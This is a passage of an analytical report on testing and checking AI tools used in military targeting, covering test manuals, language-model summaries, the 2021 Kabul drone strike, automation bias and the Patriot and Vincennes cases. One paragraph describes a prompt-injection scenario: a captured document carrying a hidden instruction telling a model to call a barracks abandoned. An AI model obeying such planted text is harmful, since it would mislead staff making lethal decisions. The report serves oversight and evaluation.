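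A software update also invalidates the inference, even if operating conditions stay the same. A vendor may retrain a detector to recognize a new launcher and accidentally make it worse at recognizing buses. Testers can rerun the old 300 images to find abilities the model has lost. But developers who have seen those images can tune the new version to them, so testers need fresh images to support a new bound.

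Full retesting after every update could leave known faults in service for longer, which is a good reason to match the amount of testing to the change. Engineers need 3,000 new trials after replacing the model, but not after correcting a misspelled menu item. The Department of Defense requires test organizations to automate as much as possible, which makes repeated tests cheaper, although people still have to collect and label new images.

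The manual extends testing into operational use. New sensors or data feeds can require another evaluation, and test organizations have to help detect changes in the data and help return the system to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. This monitoring depends on users finding out about errors. Suppose the error rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, and users learn the truth about one label in ten. After 1,000 labels, they would know of about five errors instead of one. If they learn the truth about only one label in 100, they would probably know of at most one error and could easily miss the change.

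### Language models fall outside the manual

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make a series of choices by rewarding good results. The Department of Defense said it would update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature. In July 2026, the Department of War's official index, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed the December 2024 version with no changes. The 2025 guidebook also leaves the problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

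The exclusion leaves testers without a specific procedure for language models, though it does not forbid forces to use them or, by itself, exempt them from the department's general rules on testing software. Forces already use these models. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

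Congress has ordered the Pentagon to fill part of this gap. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI models. The team must include test procedures and performance standards and set the level of assessment by the risk of each use. The framework is due June 1, 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The department aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release, so a model released in October 2026 could be in use for half a year before the framework exists.

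A system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, to count as major. The Maven Smart System easily exceeds that number. A ranking tool used by 40 targeteers would not count as major, although its errors could be just as deadly.

Other efforts are less specific. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the government to create standard test methods, but War on the Rocks notes that it does not name an office responsible for assurance or fund the work. The Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote the manual, had lost about half its staff the year before. Intelligence agencies have separate duties under the 2026 authorization act, which requires testing standards and benchmarks for the publicly available models they use, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Lawfare describes the standards as risk-based.

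In October 2026 the Pentagon also issued contract language for buying language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, it calls for models that prioritize factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about a faulty output, which is too slow to help anyone planning an air strike. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that the White House memorandum behind the guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

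### What testing a language model would involve

Errors are harder to define for a language model than for a launcher detector, whose labels are either right or wrong. A language model may write a paragraph with 20 claims in it, and a slightly different paragraph the next time, so testers have to decide what counts as an error before they can measure the error rate.

#### Summaries

For summaries, testers could assemble several hundred target folders and have analysts list the facts that a summary of each must include. They could add known traps, such as one report filed twice, a ten-year-old observation with a recent edit date, or a source who later withdrew a claim. They would then count claims the folder does not support, important facts the summary leaves out, and changes in certainty, as when "possibly a missile store" becomes "a missile store".

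Omissions and outdated facts each need a separate count. A summary can leave out the clinic even if every sentence in it is true. Although the manual excludes generative AI, it defines a hallucination as content that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source content". By that definition, a model that accurately repeats an obsolete record has not hallucinated.

Error rates per claim look better than error rates per summary. If each claim has a 99 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has about an 82 percent chance of containing no errors. A vendor could therefore report 99 percent accuracy per claim even though nearly one in five summaries contains an error.

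#### Rankings and recommendations

Testers can score a ranking by how many real missile stores reach the part of the list that analysts will examine. They should also reorder the folders, reword the request and change irrelevant details, such as the name of a town, to see whether the ranking changes. If a warehouse drops from third to thirtieth place because its folder came last, the ranking depends on something other than the evidence.

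Many decisions have no single correct recommendation. Testers can still score recommendations against firm limits, such as the no-strike list and the rules of engagement. To grade what those limits don't cover, officers could review recommendations without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. If the officers disagree on a quarter of the cases, testers cannot use the grades to distinguish between models that perform similarly.

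Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. Suppose a model recommends a strike on the warehouse in 90 percent of runs with the same folder. If two staffs each run it once, 18 percent of the time one will see a recommendation to strike and the other will not (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but the model may still respond differently to a reworded question. High consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ten runs on each of 30 folders do not amount to 300 independent trials.

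#### A test system for new models

*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked industry for a system that could test any vendor's model against mission-specific benchmarks as soon as the model appears. Proposals were due on March 24, 2026. The unit wanted to compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same work. It also wanted tests with poor network connections and with adversarial prompts, which are inputs that try to make a model misbehave. For instance, an enemy might leave a document for US forces to capture that contains a hidden instruction telling the model to describe a barracks as abandoned.

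Comparing analysts' work with and without AI takes many folders. If analysts working alone make a serious mistake in 10 percent of folders and the tool cuts that to 5 percent, testers need about 435 folders in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 20 minutes per folder, the test would take 290 hours of analysts' time. Ten analysts could do that in under a week, so a 30-day schedule does not rule out a serious test. Assembling folders with known answers takes much longer, and testers would have to do it before the model is released.

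#### Published error rates

The error rates that War on the Rocks cites come from HalluLens, a benchmark of general factual questions. Leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of its short questions, and invented details about things that don't exist up to 94 percent of the time. Such inventions matter for intelligence work because an analyst may ask about a militia that an informant made up. The right answer then is that there is no information.

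Neither result comes from a military or intelligence task. Answering from memory is different from summarizing supplied documents, and a model may make fewer factual errors when it has the source text. Performance also varies so much between models and tasks that nobody can derive an error rate for target summaries from the HalluLens figures. The figures do show that fluent writing is no evidence of accuracy, and they are a good reason for staff to demand test results on their own kind of documents.

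Ideally, someone other than the vendor would produce such results, but according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent testing facilities of its own. Public benchmarks are also weak because the questions may have been in a model's training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. That could keep questions from leaking if developers never see the data, but a military staff would still need a test built from military cases.

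### Stronger guidance on testing than on oversight

A test result affects a life-critical decision only if someone has to act on it. Lugo and Davis examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software make this obligation clear. They considered a hypothetical AI program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They compared it with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the rules.

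They rated guidance "explicit" if it gives a direct instruction, such as who must do something or what a document must contain. "Partial" means that relevant guidance exists but is too vague for different offices to apply in the same way. The targeting program received one explicit rating and four partial ones:

| Subject | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance sits in supplemental documents |
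| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of origin and labeling quality |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record that links each release to its data and model |
| Management after release | Partial | No firm triggers for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review points or decision criteria |

The explicit rating for testing depends on guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The core rules contain less guidance on how to judge a system whose outputs vary. An office that reads only those rules might test a targeting model the same way it would test the flight planner, by checking that a given input produces the expected output. Lugo and Davis found that approach generally sufficient for the flight planner.

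One person with experience in defense acquisition made the ratings, and nobody repeated them independently. Lugo and Davis also did not assess DoD Manual 5000.101, which contains detailed instructions on testing systems with their operators. Including it might have strengthened the ratings for testing and possibly for oversight. It would have changed little for language models, which the manual excludes.

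The supplemental guidance may also reach offices slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Those GAO examined included target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out several steps on its own. A council that helps offices share methods for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Six of the ten defense organizations GAO surveyed said sharing such resources would help.

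Lugo and Davis found useful guidance on human oversight, covering accountability and limiting a system to its intended uses, but no fixed point at which someone must review the evidence and decide whether the system may stay in use. Suppose testers accept a launcher detector with an error rate below 1 percent, and six months later a unit finds 12 errors in 400 labels, or 3 percent. The test plan can include a method for measuring that rise, but nobody has to switch the detector off unless the program office has written its own rule.

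## Checking a single output before acting on it

A launcher detector that passes its tests can still be wrong about a particular building. Before a strike, staff have to check the specific claim they would be acting on, for example that a warehouse across the road from a clinic holds missile parts tonight.

### Testing a claim about one building

That claim combines four statements: a building stands at these coordinates, it is the building the reports describe, the enemy has stored missile parts in it, and the parts are still there. A staff officer can write down each statement and look for the observation that supports it. Any statement without one is an assumption. The link between the reports and a particular building deserves the closest look, because that is where the Belgrade targeting went wrong.

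New collection can then test the weakest part. It helps most when the building would look very different if the claim were false. Suppose trucks unload on 60 percent of nights at a missile store and on 20 percent of nights at a furniture warehouse. Seeing trucks unload tonight multiplies the odds that the building is a missile store rather than a warehouse by 60 / 20 = 3. A picture of an intact roof confirms that the building exists, but it is equally likely in both cases, so even a recent one leaves the odds unchanged.

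Staff should also search the no-strike list and public sources, such as maps, phone books, health registers and the websites of aid groups. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a protected place is nearby, but seldom to zero. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a clinic within the weapon's reach, and the list includes 82 percent of clinics. If a search of the list finds nothing, the chance is still about 2 percent (0.1 × 0.18 / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9)). Over 400 such strikes, about eight would be expected to have a clinic within reach.

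At most buildings, staff can find some evidence that supports the target identification. They learn more if they decide beforehand what would rule the target out, such as patients arriving in the morning or a van delivering sofas, and then look for that. If a furniture warehouse gets a sofa delivery on 30 percent of days and a missile store on 1 percent, one delivery divides the odds that the building is a missile store by 30. That more than cancels three separate nights of unloading trucks, which together multiply those odds by 27.

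US doctrine allows for such findings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) describes a first step of dynamic targeting in which staff keep looking if they cannot tell what they have found. If they conclude that it is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

They may not be able to correct the database themselves. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only users with a "responsible producer" code can change records in the controlled part of MIDB, the main target database. Others send a change request to an organization that has the code. A staff that discovers the furniture business has to send that request as well as cancel its own strike. Otherwise, the next staff to open the record will start from the same mistake.

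### Required and optional checks in US doctrine

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Target validation, with legal review | Required |
| Comparison with the no-strike list | A standard step, even under time pressure |
| Collateral damage estimate | Required for every target that planners have matched with a weapon |
| Vetting by outside agencies | Optional |
| Second look by intelligence agencies before the commander decides | Recommended, especially if much time has passed since target validation |
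| Check during execution that a planned target is accurately located | Described as critical |

Vetting tests the folder's description of the building, but most of the required checks, including the collateral damage estimate and the legal review, rely on that description without testing it. If a building described as a warehouse is really a school, the estimate may include the patients across the road but omit the pupils inside.

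Vetting begins with a check that the target folder contains the required entries. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule that a folder "should not be vetted" without at least minimal entries on collateral damage and on the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose. A folder can meet this rule even if those entries are wrong.

A commander may decline outside vetting but must still do what is feasible to verify the target, for instance by sending a drone or asking an analyst from another unit to start again from the raw reports. The 2016 standards hold the joint force responsible for the quality of target intelligence even when another agency produced it. Aftergood (2016) points out in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* that the standards also warn, in bold type, that a failure of due diligence can have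 "negative strategic repercussions" in extreme cases.

### Why a repeated report adds nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that a warehouse holds missile parts, which is odds of 1 to 4. An informant then reports seeing the parts. The analyst judges such a report six times as likely if the parts are there as if they are not, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60 percent. Later an allied intelligence service reports the same thing. If the allies have their own informant, who is equally reliable, the odds are multiplied by six again and become 36 to 4, or 90 percent. If the allies were passing on the original informant's story, the probability stays at 60 percent.

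Having two informants rather than one can determine whether the strike goes ahead. If the threshold for acting is 80 percent, the commander's confidence would be above it with two informants and well below it with one.

Often nobody knows whether the allied report is a copy. Suppose an informant reports missile parts 60 percent of the time when they are present and 10 percent of the time when they are not, which gives the same factor of six. If there is an even chance that the allied report is a copy, the probability is 69 percent, which is lower than the 75 percent halfway between 60 and 90. This is because two separate informants rarely make the same mistake, so if the story is false, the agreement probably comes from copying. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the probability from 90 to 83 percent. Calling the allies to ask where they got their information may therefore be more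 useful than a third report.

Reports from different authors can also contain the same error. Two analysts who watch the same drone video may be misled by the same shadows and overhanging trees. A decoy truck of the right size and shape may fool both a radar and a camera. An analyst who already knows a colleague's answer tends to see it in the picture. Staff can easily remove this last influence by giving the second analyst the video without the label and asking what the building is.

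### Checking generated text

A language model that summarizes the target folder combines reports, guesses and its own wording in the same even prose. The reader has to take it apart again. For each claim that matters to the decision, someone should open the cited source and compare the two. In this invented example, every citation leads to a real document:

| Sentence in the summary | What the cited source contains | Result |
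|---|---|---|
| Six trucks unloaded on the night of May 3 | Drone video of six trucks, dated May 3 | Supported |
| The enemy unloads at night to avoid surveillance | The same video | An inference about motive |
| The building stores missile parts | An informant "thought the crates might be for missiles" | Overstated |
| Intercepted calls confirm the deliveries | A call about a delivery to another town | Unsupported |

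CSET warns about fabricated justifications, so a citation that looks right does not replace reading the document itself. A quotation beside the link does not replace it either, because the model may have made that up too.

A summary can include inferences, which are a normal part of intelligence work, but the reader should be able to tell them from reported facts, and an analyst should be willing to defend each one. The sentence about surveillance might be right, but trucks also arrive at night because the roads are empty or because afternoons are too hot for unloading sofas. If no analyst will take responsibility for the inference, the staff should delete it.

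Checking 20 claims at two minutes each takes 40 minutes. If staff have less time, they can start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. In this case, those are the claims about what the building stores and whether the calls are about this town. Staff can check the exact number of trucks later.

#### Looking for omissions

Checking every citation in a summary does not reveal what the summary left out. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Fact-checking the answer would not have exposed the problem, because the answer was true but did not say which empire would fall.

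Suppose the warehouse folder holds 40 documents and the summary cites six of them accurately. One of the other 34 is a note that a furniture company rented the building in March. An analyst who reads five uncited documents at random has about a 15 percent chance of finding it. Searching the whole folder for words such as "rented", "moved", "school" and "clinic" is much more likely to find it and takes less time. Reading the newest uncited documents first also helps, because they are the most likely to contradict an old record.

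Before reading the summary, staff can also list the facts they need, such as who uses the building now, who last saw it and whether anyone has objected to the target. The list makes missing answers easy to notice, whereas readers who start with a fluent summary tend to judge it by what it includes.

Asking the model for evidence that a target is invalid can quickly turn up an overlooked document. If the model reports none, that proves little, because it may have missed the same document twice. And if the document was never in the files under review, neither the model nor the person checking its output will find it there, so someone has to search other sources.

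### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard near the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had no connection to the Islamic State.

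People watched live video for eight hours, compared it with intelligence reports and reached the wrong conclusion. No language model or target-ranking tool appears in the public accounts.

#### Eight hours of observation

General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, gave a timeline of the strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the team received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted, and several mentioned a white Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, was thought to use, so up to six Reaper drones watched it that morning.

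A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. Its occupants collected a bag and drove on, and the drones followed. At 9:35 the car stopped at a compound that included the aid group's office. Men unloaded bags and jugs there at 11:19, at about the time a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. That afternoon, men at the office loaded the trunk with what analysts took to be explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, and the missile struck at 4:53.

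Central Command's investigation describes how analysts interpreted these scenes. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of the investigation, which Khan obtained for the New York Times through a lawsuit. The table compares the analysts' interpretations with what reporters and officials later established.

| Observation | Reading at the time | Later explanation |
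|---|---|---|
| Stop at the watched compound | Visit to an ISIS-K safe house | The home of Ahmadi's boss |
| A man hands over a bag | Possible link to the airport bombing | His employer's laptop |
| Stops all over the city | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | Taking colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully load containers | Explosives | Water for his family |
| A man in the courtyard | An accomplice | Ahmadi's cousin |
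| A fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Probably a propane or gas tank |

#### How the early belief shaped later readings

Almost every item in the list depends on the first. For example, loading a trunk carefully is unremarkable unless the car has just come from a bomb-maker. The bag mattered because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds that Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan and that Ahmadi carried water because his home's supply was unreliable.

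Each of these scenes was roughly as likely in an aid worker's day as in an attacker's, so, in the terms used for the warehouse, each should have multiplied the odds by about 1. Suppose analysts start at odds of 1 to 4 and double them after each of five such scenes. They end at 8 to 1, or 89 percent, when the correct probability is still 20 percent. Each further scene they treat this way makes them more certain.

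McKenzie denied that the strike was rushed, saying the team had spent eight hours "crosschecking" the video against all available intelligence. But with 60 reports to check against, even an innocent driver would probably match at least one. If each report has a 5 percent chance of fitting something he does in a day, the chance of at least one match is about 95 percent. The match with the report about the cell leader's supplies may have been such a coincidence.

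The original intelligence may have been partly right. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 meters from the watched compound. McKenzie still said in September that the compound itself belonged to ISIS-K, but the Times identified it as the home of Ahmadi's boss. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, said the error was in connecting the intelligence to "that house and that car". As in Belgrade, the staff linked real information to the wrong building.

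According to Just Security, the strike team did not know that the car had stopped at the office of an American aid group. The team could have checked the address during the more than seven hours between that stop and the strike. The address would have provided an ordinary reason for the passengers, the bags and the jugs, although it would not have cleared the driver by itself, since an attacker can work for an aid group.

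The strike was also less urgent than it seemed. One person told investigators that new intelligence before the strike indicated the attack would not come until the following day. The team fired anyway because it feared losing the car.

#### What the cameras showed of the children

The team got two separate questions wrong: whether Ahmadi was an attacker and who was standing near his car. It reported two adult men at the scene. Said later found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before launch, though he called that evidence "100 percent not obvious". A CIA drone also following the car detected children moments before impact, according to the Times, but the warning did not reach the team in time. Supporting crews and analysts could give the team context only through a secure chat.

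Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm, found in the investigation that trees and a roof overhang also hid part of the courtyard. It describes similar cases. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a team killed a child it had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object", and reviewers recognized a person only when they replayed the video on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa, Syria, in 2016, forces watched a building for six hours and still mistook civilians for armed men. Airwars chose these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often long observation fails. They do show that watching the same blurred picture for longer does not provide a second source.

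#### The Inspector General's recommendations

Said's full report is classified. The public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), states that he interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom took part in the strike. He found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns. He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand.

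Said's most specific proposal was a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the assessment. *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (Associated Press, 2021) quotes him explaining that this person would point out that the activity on the screen could be hostile but "could also be very benign", and ask "what is it exactly that we're looking at?" The proposal was meant for urgent defensive strikes in cities, since Said noted that planned counterterrorism strikes allow days to gather information.

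Just Security considers that limit too narrow, because the analysts in Kabul used methods the military had developed over many years of drone strikes. It also asks why such a basic safeguard was not already in place. The objection is persuasive because confirmation bias can occur without a deadline. Staff who have studied a warehouse for a month may be more attached to their theory than staff who have followed a car since that morning.

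A challenger would probably have helped most in the morning, before the team had spent hours following the car. The useful questions were simple: how many innocent drivers in Kabul would do the same things, who occupied the building where the car had stopped, and what the team would expect to see if it had the wrong Corolla. To press these questions, a challenger needs access to the raw video and reports, a direct line to the people flying the drones, and enough rank or backing to delay the strike. Someone who sees only the team's conclusions has little basis for questioning them.

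Challenges can also stop correct strikes. Suppose ten of 100 proposed strikes are wrong, and a challenger stops five of those along with nine of the 90 correct ones. The challenges are worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A challenger who objects to everything will stop more correct strikes, or commanders will stop listening. Said claimed only that a red team might help, and a defense official familiar with his report said that even better communication might not have prevented the strike.

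In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included training against cognitive bias. Its future is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the second Trump administration sought to close the center Congress had created for such training and doctrine, although closing it would require a change in the law.

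### Automated cross-checks

Software can do some of the more tedious checks. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. Its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every search includes the no-strike list, and that the user chooses the distance, the other sources and how many times to run the search during targeting. Palantir acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date and suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs, social media posts and reports from aid workers. AI tools could scan these for signs of civilians, which a targeteer could then accept or reject.

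All this comes from a vendor's account, which gives no error rates. The idea is sound for errors that existing records can reveal. A program can detect that a phone book lists an embassy at the coordinates of a supposed military office, that the last observation of a warehouse is ten years old, or that two reports have the same original source. It can check every target on the list and repeat the search an hour before the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, and that the Pentagon announced an initiative for AI agents after the strike on the school in Minab.

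Suppose a staff has 400 targets, and analysts missed a protected place near ten of them. A program that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag about 28 targets. People can examine those closely, which they could not do for all 400. But the 372 unflagged targets still include two of the ten that are near a missed protected place.

Adding more programs helps only if they draw on different information. If three programs each miss 20 percent of protected places, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same place in 0.8 percent of cases, or eight in 1,000. If they search copies of the same list, all three will miss the same 200 in 1,000. Either way, the screen shows three green lights for each place that all three miss. Automated checks can therefore repeat the embassy database problem faster. Public sources do not always fix this, because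 websites also copy from one another. Before buying a new check, a staff should ask which records it uses that the existing checks do not.

A radius search also takes the target's coordinates as its center. If an analyst has placed the warehouse 300 meters from its true position, the program searches the wrong neighborhood and may correctly report that neighborhood as clear. If the target is a moving car, someone has to run the search again at every stop.

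Software can also help test an interpretation. Probasco and colleagues mention a research program run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, that is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. Software of this kind could have listed harmless reasons to load jugs into a car. Like a human challenger, it would have been limited by the information it received, and could have identified the 9:35 stop as an aid group's office only if someone had given it a directory with that address.

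David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, welcomes such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but considers them irrelevant to a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. They may be irrelevant to a strike on a buried command post, but ports, railway yards and power stations usually have people living nearby, and a staff that must approve thousands of targets a day has no other practical way to look for civilians around each one.

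## How people rely on machine outputs

Commanders often answer worries about wrong outputs by pointing out that a person makes the decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say*, the retired general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. This distinction could lead someone to conclude, though Deptula does not, that an output needs less assurance because a person will review it. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that even the word "support" implies that software strengthens the human role, when in some cases it appears to weaken it.

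Human review works as a safeguard only if reviewers have the time to examine an output, independent information to compare it with, the competence to notice an error, and the authority to stop the action. If each condition held in 80 percent of reviews, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41 percent (0.8^4). Even then, a reviewer might still follow the machine.

### Time to review

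+972 Magazine's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds for each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. That is too short to find out whether, for example, a militant has given his phone to his brother. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 outputs in 5.6 hours, but at ten minutes each the work would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

The figure is disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post article. It attributes Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, but does not give another review time. That explanation is compatible with short reviews, since a commander who accepts a certain share of wrong names has little reason to require longer ones.

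In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that US forces had attacked 2,000 separate targets in four days with the help of AI during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Over four eight-hour days, 11 people could have spent ten minutes on each target, and 63 people could have spent an hour on each. A force of that size could easily have assigned that many people, so a lack of reviewers would have been a staffing choice. The declaration does not show how long anyone spent on a target, and staff may have developed many of the targets months earlier.

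Extra reviewers do not give the commander more time. One person approving all 2,000 targets would have had less than three minutes for each, even without sleeping. Officials reportedly want 1,000 decisions an hour from Maven. At that rate, ten-minute reviews would require 167 people working at all times.

Even reviewers with enough time may stop looking for errors when errors are rare. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, someone who reviews 48 a day sees an error about every two days. At 0.1 percent, they see one about once a month, and every doubt they raise in between turns out to be unfounded.

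### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, such as a label that identifies a bus as a launcher, or to do nothing because no alert appeared. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A reviewer who accepts a wrong label when no available evidence contradicts it has made a mistake, but has not necessarily shown automation bias.

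Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust one's own judgment over a machine's advice, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. A staff that ignored every output would avoid automation bias but gain nothing from the software. Reviewers therefore need to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a general warning to be skeptical does not teach them how.

Reviewers can become worse at catching software's errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a detector gets 10 percent of its labels wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so 4 wrong labels in every 100 get through. A better version gets only 2 percent wrong, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20 percent of the errors, so 1.6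 in 100 get through. The new version is still safer, but a staff that assumed reviewers still caught 60 percent would expect 0.8 in 100, half the true number.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance, attributes the losses to a mix of human and machine failures.

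The Patriot crews had little independent information. The radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars were inadequate, and some batteries had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened.

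The Defense Science Board describes a largely automatic operating protocol and crews "trained to trust the system’s software". That training makes it hard to blame the crews' own bias, because crews who follow their instructions and have no contrary evidence are doing what the Army taught them. The board also found that the data often did not establish the exact causes.

The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which operators have little time and most of the fast objects on the screen are hostile. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about four false alarms along with the nine real missiles, so almost a third of their alarms would have been false.

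The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with matching changes to software, displays and training. It also judged the missile defense a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. More human control therefore carries a risk, because a pause that saves a friendly pilot could also let a real missile through.

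### USS Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded.

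| What crew members reported or believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was descending, at about 7,800 feet | It was climbing, and was at about 12,950 feet at launch |
| Its speed was 445 knots | Its speed was about 385 knots |
| It sent a signal linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground |
| It was not flying like an airliner | It was in a 20-mile-wide air corridor, three or four miles off the center line |

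The crew expected an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the July 4 weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up the military signal on a device whose range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, and announced a possible F-14. Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which the mind rejects data that don't fit the story it expects.

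The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His air defense adviser passed on the reports without checking the altitude on his own console. The adviser was qualified to read the display and could have noticed the error there. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but the investigation does not support their account that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis supplied largely correct data on height, speed and position, which some of the crew misread and others did not check. The case is more like the 2021 Kabul strike,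 in which an early belief shaped how analysts interpreted later scenes.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been decisive. Crowe doubted that it was, given the unanswered warnings and the short time available. None of them found the captain culpable.

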